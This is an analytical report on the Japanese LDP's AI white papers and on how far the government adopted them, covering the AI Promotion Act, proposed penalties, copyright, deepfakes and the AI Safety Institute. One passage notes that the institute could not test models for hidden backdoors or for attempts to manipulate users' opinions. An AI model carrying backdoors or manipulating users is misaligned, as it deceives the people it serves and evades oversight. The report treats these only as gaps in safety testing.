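In its May 2026 *AI White Paper 2.0*, the subcommittee responded to this weakness by asking the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, including penalties, against "bad-faith operators" that ignore requests under Article 16. It argued that in an emergency Japan must not have less information than the United States, Europe or China, whose governments have broader powers. It also asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. Such reporting was one of the main ideas of the 2024 draft.

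The subcommittee also criticised how Japan makes laws. Officials usually begin legislative work once they can show a need for it, which often means after a serious accident. The members thought this too slow for AI agents, whose mistakes could affect people's lives and property, and wanted the legislature to review and update binding rules continuously. One of their examples was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find large numbers of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026.

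Lawmakers who legislate early have to guess which models will be dangerous, and they may choose a poor threshold. But a duty to answer questions is less risky than a ban, because a company questioned by mistake loses only some time.

In the AI Basic Plan of 14 July 2026, the government committed to continuously reviewing its AI rules, including the Act. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary told the responsible minister to proceed with the review, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft on 11 November, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported in *AI Act Review*. Under the draft, companies whose AI exceeded a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the state. The state could make recommendations and then issue orders backed by penalties.

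A week later the group presented an outline covering providers of powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as chemical or biological agents. It would also cover foreign companies. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. A company with poor safety measures would therefore have a chance to fix them before being punished.

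The government's AI strategy panel outlined the draft amendment on 27 November, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the draft included on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison. Under the amendment, the developer in the example would break the law by refusing to explain. The fine would hardly trouble a company of that size, so the inspections and the threat of prison may matter more. The EU's AI law, by comparison, allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

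### Copyright and performers' voices

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use works without permission for purposes such as data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. This generally covers AI training, including commercial training. The article does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. AI output, such as a picture, can still infringe copyright if it is too similar to an existing work and derives from it.

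Many creators object that they cannot refuse to have their work used for AI training and are not paid for it. One expert told the government's AI Strategy Council in June 2025 that copyright rules had not kept up and that this made creators anxious. The expert considered free training very important for AI but pointed out that foreign companies also benefit from it, according to the council's minutes (2025).

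The party has not asked for a change to Article 30-4. In *AI White Paper 2024*, the project team praised the government for clarifying the existing law and keeping it in place. Two years later the subcommittee still favoured licensing. It wanted the government to prepare model contracts and test ways to track data and distribute payments. Creators would get more help with bargaining but no general right to refuse training on their work. A developer that can legally train on a drawing for free has little reason to buy a licence unless it wants better data or fears lawsuits over the output.

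The subcommittee took a firmer position on foreign video generators. One had produced videos resembling famous Japanese works, and foreign operators had made some improvements in response to requests from the government and the LDP. The TikTok briefing in February 2026 was about another generator, Seedance 2.0. The subcommittee wanted the Cabinet Office to use the AI Promotion Act when a service often produces infringing material. Operators would have to explain their safeguards, their training data and any corrections they had made, as UPI (2026) also reported. Until the Act is amended, such a demand has the same weakness as any other request under Article 16.

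Voices are harder to protect because copyright covers a script, and performers have rights in recordings of their performances, but neither gives an actor ownership of the sound of their voice. A well-known performer may be able to use the right of publicity, which the courts developed to protect the commercial value of a famous person's identity. The subcommittee wanted the government to publicise that an unauthorised imitation can infringe this right, and to keep discussing whether performers need a new law, so it was more open to legislation on voices than on training data. Little-known voice actors would gain most from a new law, since a right based on fame protects them least.

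### Deepfakes and elections

In 2024 the project team wanted platforms to remove illegal content faster, including videos that impersonate real people, and to be more open about how they handle it. Japan's revised platform law, which took effect in April 2025, requires the largest platforms to accept removal requests from people whose rights a post has violated and to respond promptly. Victims can also use older laws on defamation and obscenity.

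These laws work best when a deepfake has an identifiable victim. A fake video of a flood may not violate anyone's rights, but *AI White Paper 2024* warned that false information in a disaster could cost lives. For such cases the team relied mainly on detection technology, fact-checking and public education.

The AI Promotion Act adds the power to investigate. The authorities can also pressure operators that do not comply by naming them publicly, a method they first used in January 2026 against sexual deepfakes, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation 2026*. Both powers help when one service produces many such images, because officials can approach the company instead of leaving each victim to complain separately.

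The Public Offices Election Act punishes people who publish falsehoods about a candidate to prevent their election. The offence can cover deepfakes because it applies regardless of the technology used, but a conviction may come long after the vote. The party's main proposal specifically on AI and elections was voluntary. In February 2024, 20 global firms agreed in Munich to combat deceptive uses of AI in elections, and later that year the party asked companies to do the same in Japan. The request was modest, given that the team behind it had named interference in democracy a year earlier as one of three areas that might need legislation.

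### Criticism from both sides

Lawyers have criticised the light-touch approach mainly because the state cannot compel companies to provide information. The 2024 draft made this point before the Act existed, and the party accepted it by asking for penalties in 2026. Creators object to training without consent, and the party's response is licensing and better enforcement against infringing output.

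The study group received 4,557 comments on its draft report, including some from bodies representing consumer advisers, newspapers, anime workers and the music industry. For ordinary users, the Act's main weakness is that it gives them no new right to an explanation or compensation. In 2026 the subcommittee responded by proposing more public advice desks and better complaint procedures at companies, which would help people use their existing rights but would not add new ones.

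Some experts defend the absence of penalties. One member of the AI Strategy Council argued in June 2025 that officials often hesitate to use harsh powers in unclear cases, and that without penalties both officials and companies could raise problems early and openly. In *Recommendations for Ensuring Appropriate AI*, Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026) preferred incentives. They wanted more companies to publish voluntary transparency reports, which investors could use to pressure management. Both approaches suit companies that care about their reputation in Japan, but penalties are meant for companies that do not.

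The software industry worried that new duties would slow adoption. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, supported the 2024 draft's aims but objected to much of its method. It feared that companies would flood regulators with reports and have to reveal trade secrets. It also wanted to remove the outside testing requirement because a separate team inside the company could do the testing. Above all, it wanted the law to cover risky uses instead of powerful models. An AI system that manages a doctor's appointments, for example, is much less dangerous than one that decides who qualifies for treatment.

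That distinction makes sense for hospitals and banks, but less sense for a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software, because the danger comes from what anyone with access could do with it. The project team replied in 2024 that sensible rules encourage adoption by making people feel safe. The Cabinet Office's own figures give the industry's warning little support. When it presented the AI bill, it reported that 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56% in China, which had had binding rules for generative AI since 2023. The two countries differ in many other ways, but Japan had no AI law to slow adoption when it fell behind.

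## How much of what it proposes does the government adopt?

The Diet left the binding duties of the 2024 draft out of the AI Promotion Act, but the LDP still counts the Act among its successes. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, the party's subcommittee wrote that the visions in its earlier papers had been "reliably translated into real policy". Besides the Act, it listed the AI Strategy Council, the Hiroshima AI Process, large-scale computing power and the guidelines for AI businesses.

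All of these came after the first white paper, but the timing is weak evidence of influence, because a government can have its own reasons for doing what its party wants. It helps to know what officials were already doing when the party made each request, and who else was asking for the same thing.

### The AI Strategy Council and the G7

The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, sat under an existing council of all cabinet ministers, according to the AI Institutional Study Group. It first met on 11 May 2023, two days after Taira's team handed its white paper to Kishida. Recruiting the experts and preparing the meeting would have taken longer than that, so the handover cannot have led to the council's creation.

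The draft of 30 March could have influenced the government's AI policy, since it called for a new national AI strategy and the government had six weeks to act on it. But Kishida also met Altman in those weeks, and on 24 April officials from several ministries held the first meeting of an AI Strategy Team to coordinate policy across ministries.

The government had also created councils for earlier AI strategies. One drew up the 2019 strategy and another the 2022 strategy, according to a timeline by the American think tank CSIS (2025). With ChatGPT in the news every day, a new council was likely even without the white paper, though the party may have made it happen sooner.

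The party has a weaker claim to credit for the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 by rotation. AI was on the agenda when its digital ministry and other ministries hosted their G7 counterparts at the end of April, before Kishida had formally received the white paper. The G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May and approved the finished framework in December.

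Japan had taken this line in diplomacy long before the AI project team existed. The subcommittee itself says in the 2026 white paper that Japan proposed principles for AI development during its G7 chairmanship in 2016. The LDP's team wrote in its April 2023 summary that Japan should reconsider how far its rules stood from Western ones, which fits well with common guidelines. But the summit took place less than six months after ChatGPT's release, so officials had reason enough to put AI on the programme without a white paper.

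The process continued after that year's chairmanship ended. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected reports from developers on how they follow the code, and 56 countries and regions have joined a group of supporters, according to the Cabinet Office.

The digital headquarters claimed to have influenced the government as early as 14 December 2023, in the LDP's *Urgent Proposal on Ensuring AI Safety and Promoting Its Use*. It wrote that the white paper "etc." had prompted the government to speed up its work on AI, and gave the council and the Hiroshima process as examples. The "etc." makes the claim much easier to defend because it avoids crediting the white paper alone.

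### A safety institute in two months

The main request in that proposal was for an AI safety institute that would bring together experts on national security, cybersecurity and AI from across the ministries, develop standards, do research and train specialists. A week later, on 21 December, Kishida announced such an institute at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council. AISI opened on 14 February 2024, two months after the proposal.

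This looks like the party's clearest success, but the government may well have been following Britain and the United States instead. In November 2023 Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety, which Kishida joined online, and both countries had announced their own AI safety institutes. The digital headquarters cited both institutes in its proposal, along with the summit and an American executive order.

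The government also cites international influences when explaining AISI's founding. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025) links it to growing international interest in AI safety. The Cabinet Office traces it to the British summit and Kishida's instruction. The Cabinet Office's account doesn't mention the party's 2023 proposal, although it was written for a paper responding to the party.

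The other requests in the proposal help distinguish the two explanations. The headquarters asked for guidelines for AI businesses, but noted in the introduction that the government was already working on them. Two ministries published the guidelines in April 2024. The headquarters also asked the government to work towards a law requiring companies to follow them, but the government did not do so, and the guidelines are still voluntary.

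The government could house the institute in an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), and Japan's allies wanted a partner. A law to enforce the guidelines would have needed a vote in the Diet and put new burdens on companies. The government adopted only the easier request, so the party's backing probably didn't decide either outcome.

### From 30 staff to 200

AISI started small. In early 2026 it had 31 staff, some of whom also had jobs elsewhere, and the 2024 supplementary budget had given it ¥380 million, according to the Cabinet Office. The British institute had more than 200 people and had started with £100 million.

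Officials said that Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had mostly written guides for companies. They said it could not build its own testing tools or run its own evaluations, and that it did not check models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to manipulate users' opinions.

On 19 December 2025 the LDP's subcommittee asked the government to expand AISI to 60 people as a first step. It also wanted AISI to become, as soon as possible, an institute that developers around the world hire to test their most powerful models before release. Other institutes would help with the testing until AISI had built its own capacity. The same day, Takaichi told ministers at the AI Strategy Headquarters to aim for 200 people, as in Britain.

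The prime minister offered 200 people within hours of reading a request for 60, probably because both sides had known about the plans for some time. Ministries had held informal talks on AISI between May and July, and on 26 November AISI's director and the Cabinet Office briefed the subcommittee on how to strengthen it. The money was already in the supplementary budget, as shown by the subcommittee's request that the government spend it properly.

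Takaichi's office may also have seen the subcommittee's draft, which members discussed on 17 December. The shared date therefore suggests that the party coordinated with the government and publicly demanded what the government was about to promise, but it does not show who had the idea.

The Cabinet Office later presented its measures as a response to the proposal, though it listed Takaichi's instruction first and the party's text second. It answered the five requests in different ways:

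| The party's request | The government's response by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| 60 staff as a first step | A goal of 200 |
| Staff on loan from every ministry | AISI works out how many people it needs and with what skills |
| Salaries above the civil service scale | METI and IPA adjust the pay rules |
| Joint responsibility for the Cabinet Office and stable funding | The Cabinet Office studies a change in the law and lasting sources of money |
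| An international AI summit in Japan soon | Officials aim for 2028 or later |

The budget was ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the sum in the previous supplementary budget. It was to pay for AISI's own testing tools and computers, methods for checking Japanese-language output, safety guidelines for AI agents and research on robots that work beside people. But a supplementary budget is a one-off and salaries have to be paid every year, so the stable funding the party wanted may matter more than the ¥8.8 billion. The government was still only studying that request.

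The party seems to have followed the officials on the AI summit. India was to host it in 2026 and Switzerland in 2027, so the Cabinet Office was considering 2028 or later for Japan. The subcommittee asked for a summit in fiscal 2028 in the white paper that May.

AISI had 31 staff in early 2026. In July the government again promised to increase the number, and on 22 October Kihara asked for AISI to be strengthened further, according to the Prime Minister's Office. AISI was therefore probably still short of 200 staff.

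### How the government makes the AI Basic Plan

The AI Strategy Headquarters has been the central body for AI policy since the AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. The prime minister chairs it, every cabinet minister belongs to it, and it can ask public bodies to cooperate, according to the Cabinet Office. A panel of experts advises it, and the Cabinet Office's AI policy office serves as its secretariat. The headquarters agrees on a draft of the AI Basic Plan, which sets each ministry's tasks, and the cabinet then adopts the plan.

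The government's AI headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, for 20 minutes. The prime minister and thirteen other ministers spoke, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Ministers can approve a plan in a meeting that short but can hardly write one, and officials draft it beforehand. The LDP's digital headquarters has its best chance of changing a plan during that drafting.

The headquarters heard an outline of the first plan in October and a draft in December. Much of the structure was already in place. At the September meeting, then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba had named four aims: to use AI, to create it, to make it more trustworthy and to work alongside it. The government kept all four as the basic policies in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which the cabinet adopted on 23 December. The party's members may have changed details, but they did not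 design the framework at their hearings.

The party could also influence the government through Taira, the former head of its AI project team, who as digital minister could now argue for its ideas among the ministers who approved the plan. At the September meeting, he asked for better methods of evaluating AI, a shared AI service for the government and a review of rules that hold AI back, and the government put all three in the plan. The Digital Agency was already building the AI service, so Taira was partly asking for support for his own ministry's work.

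At the same meeting, the minister for AI promised to review the plan at least once a year. In December, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered a fuller version by the following summer, with investment targets, rule changes and a data strategy. The subcommittee therefore wrote its 2026 white paper for a revision she had already ordered.

### What the second plan took from the white paper

The headquarters approved the draft of the second plan on 10 July 2026, about seven weeks after the date on the white paper. Some passages are almost the same in both.

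The subcommittee wanted Japan to develop technical capabilities, centred on AISI, for evaluating models, tracing their outputs, building in guardrails and sharing information in a crisis. The Cabinet Office's draft lists the same capabilities in the same order. The passages on computing power for researchers also match. In both, the government is to secure it quickly, set common conditions of use and make contracts easier.

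A third passage is about people harmed by AI. The subcommittee wanted better complaint systems at companies and more public advice desks where people could get "appropriate advice and redress". The government promised both, but left out redress and mentioned only "appropriate advice and the like".

These matches are too close to be accidental, but they do not show who wrote the words first. The education ministry had briefed the subcommittee on AI for science in February, and some of the same experts advised both the party and the government. A phrase that appears in both the white paper and the plan could therefore have come from an official.

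"AI Sovereignty" is stronger evidence of the party's influence. The government adopted the term and much of its meaning, including the emphasis on defence, public administration and critical infrastructure. But the idea was only partly new, because the government had already promised in the first plan to secure Japan's "autonomy and indispensability".

The government was less willing to accept the party's numbers:

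| White paper, May 2026 | Second AI Basic Plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| "AI Sovereignty" | Adopted under the same name |
| Regular revision of electricity demand forecasts | Adopted |
| Review of the AI Promotion Act, including possible penalties | Continuous review, with no mention of penalties |
| AI task force in the Cabinet Secretariat | A team there with a similar role |
| More than twice as many staff for the AI policy office | A stronger secretariat, no number |
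| 3,000 advanced AI researchers in five years | More AI researchers, no number |
| ¥1 trillion for AI in science over five years | Support for AI in science, no sum |
| AX Strategy Promotion Fund | Not among the measures |

Leaving out a number is a larger concession than it looks, because ministries can then report progress on almost any promise. However, the government later went beyond the plan on penalties in the November draft amendment.

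The government also went further than the LDP on the unauthorised use of voices. The party had asked only for publicity and more discussion, but the government promised guidelines and said it might change the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

Takaichi did not mention the AX fund for the task force when she presented the draft plan. She said the government would use its "Strong and Prosperous Japan" investment framework for specialist AI and robotics, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Kihara also left the fund out of his list of tasks for ministers in October. The government wanted to spend heavily on AI, but the party did not get a separate fund for those coordinating the policy.

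### A council to redesign the rules

The government restructured an existing council instead of setting up the commission on laws and AI that the subcommittee wanted at the Digital Agency. On 7 July Kihara announced that the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council would become the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. The new council would take charge of AX and of changing rules for the age of AI, and its secretariat would move to the Digital Agency, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

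This is close to what the party wanted, in both the work and the choice of agency. Kihara attributed it to an instruction from Takaichi in June. The white paper came out in May, so it could have influenced her, but the government also needed one council to take the lead because several were handling overlapping parts of digital reform.

The new council first met on 22 October 2026. Kihara asked ministers for three results by the end of the year: a description of what AX should look like in government, industry and daily life by 2030; principles for reforming the rules; and an action plan for getting AI into use quickly. The council had produced no results at that point, and the party had secured its creation but not yet any changes to the rules.

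### Votes from outside the party

Even a proposal that the cabinet accepts can fail in the Diet. The LDP and its partner Komeito won 215 of the 465 lower-house seats in October 2024, so they could not pass the AI Promotion Act there on their own.

The AI bill had more votes than it needed. In the lower-house committee in April 2025, the Constitutional Democratic Party, then the largest opposition party, and Nippon Ishin no Kai supported it, while the Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi opposed it (Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025)). The upper house passed it on 28 May, again with support from the Constitutional Democrats and Ishin (Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025)). The Communists and Reiwa again voted against it (Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025)).

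The lower-house committee also passed a non-binding supplementary resolution. In it, the committee asked the government for research on AI alignment (making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes), firmer action against deepfake pornography, especially images of children, and more Japanese AI services. Most of these requests were compatible with the LDP's programme, which helps to explain the large majority. The law was also easy to support because it had no penalties.

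The Communists disagreed most sharply with the LDP. Their member Tetsuya Shiokawa wanted a ban on military uses of AI, while the LDP's subcommittee later proposed building AI into all of the armed forces. The Communists were right that the Act could matter for defence, though it is not a weapons law. In the first AI Basic Plan under the Act, the government promised to promote AI to strengthen Japan's defences.

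Team Mirai, a small party that the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, is at least as keen on AI as the LDP, but it is especially interested in using technology to collect citizens' opinions and open up politics. The LDP's white papers focus much more on industry and administration. The Constitutional Democrats and Ishin accepted the Act's basic approach, judging by their votes, but they did not necessarily agree with the LDP on copyright, jobs or military AI.

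Ishin became the LDP's coalition partner in October 2025, and the LDP won back a lower-house majority in February 2026. But it still lacks its own majority in the upper house, so it will need other parties' votes to pass the penalties in the planned amendment.
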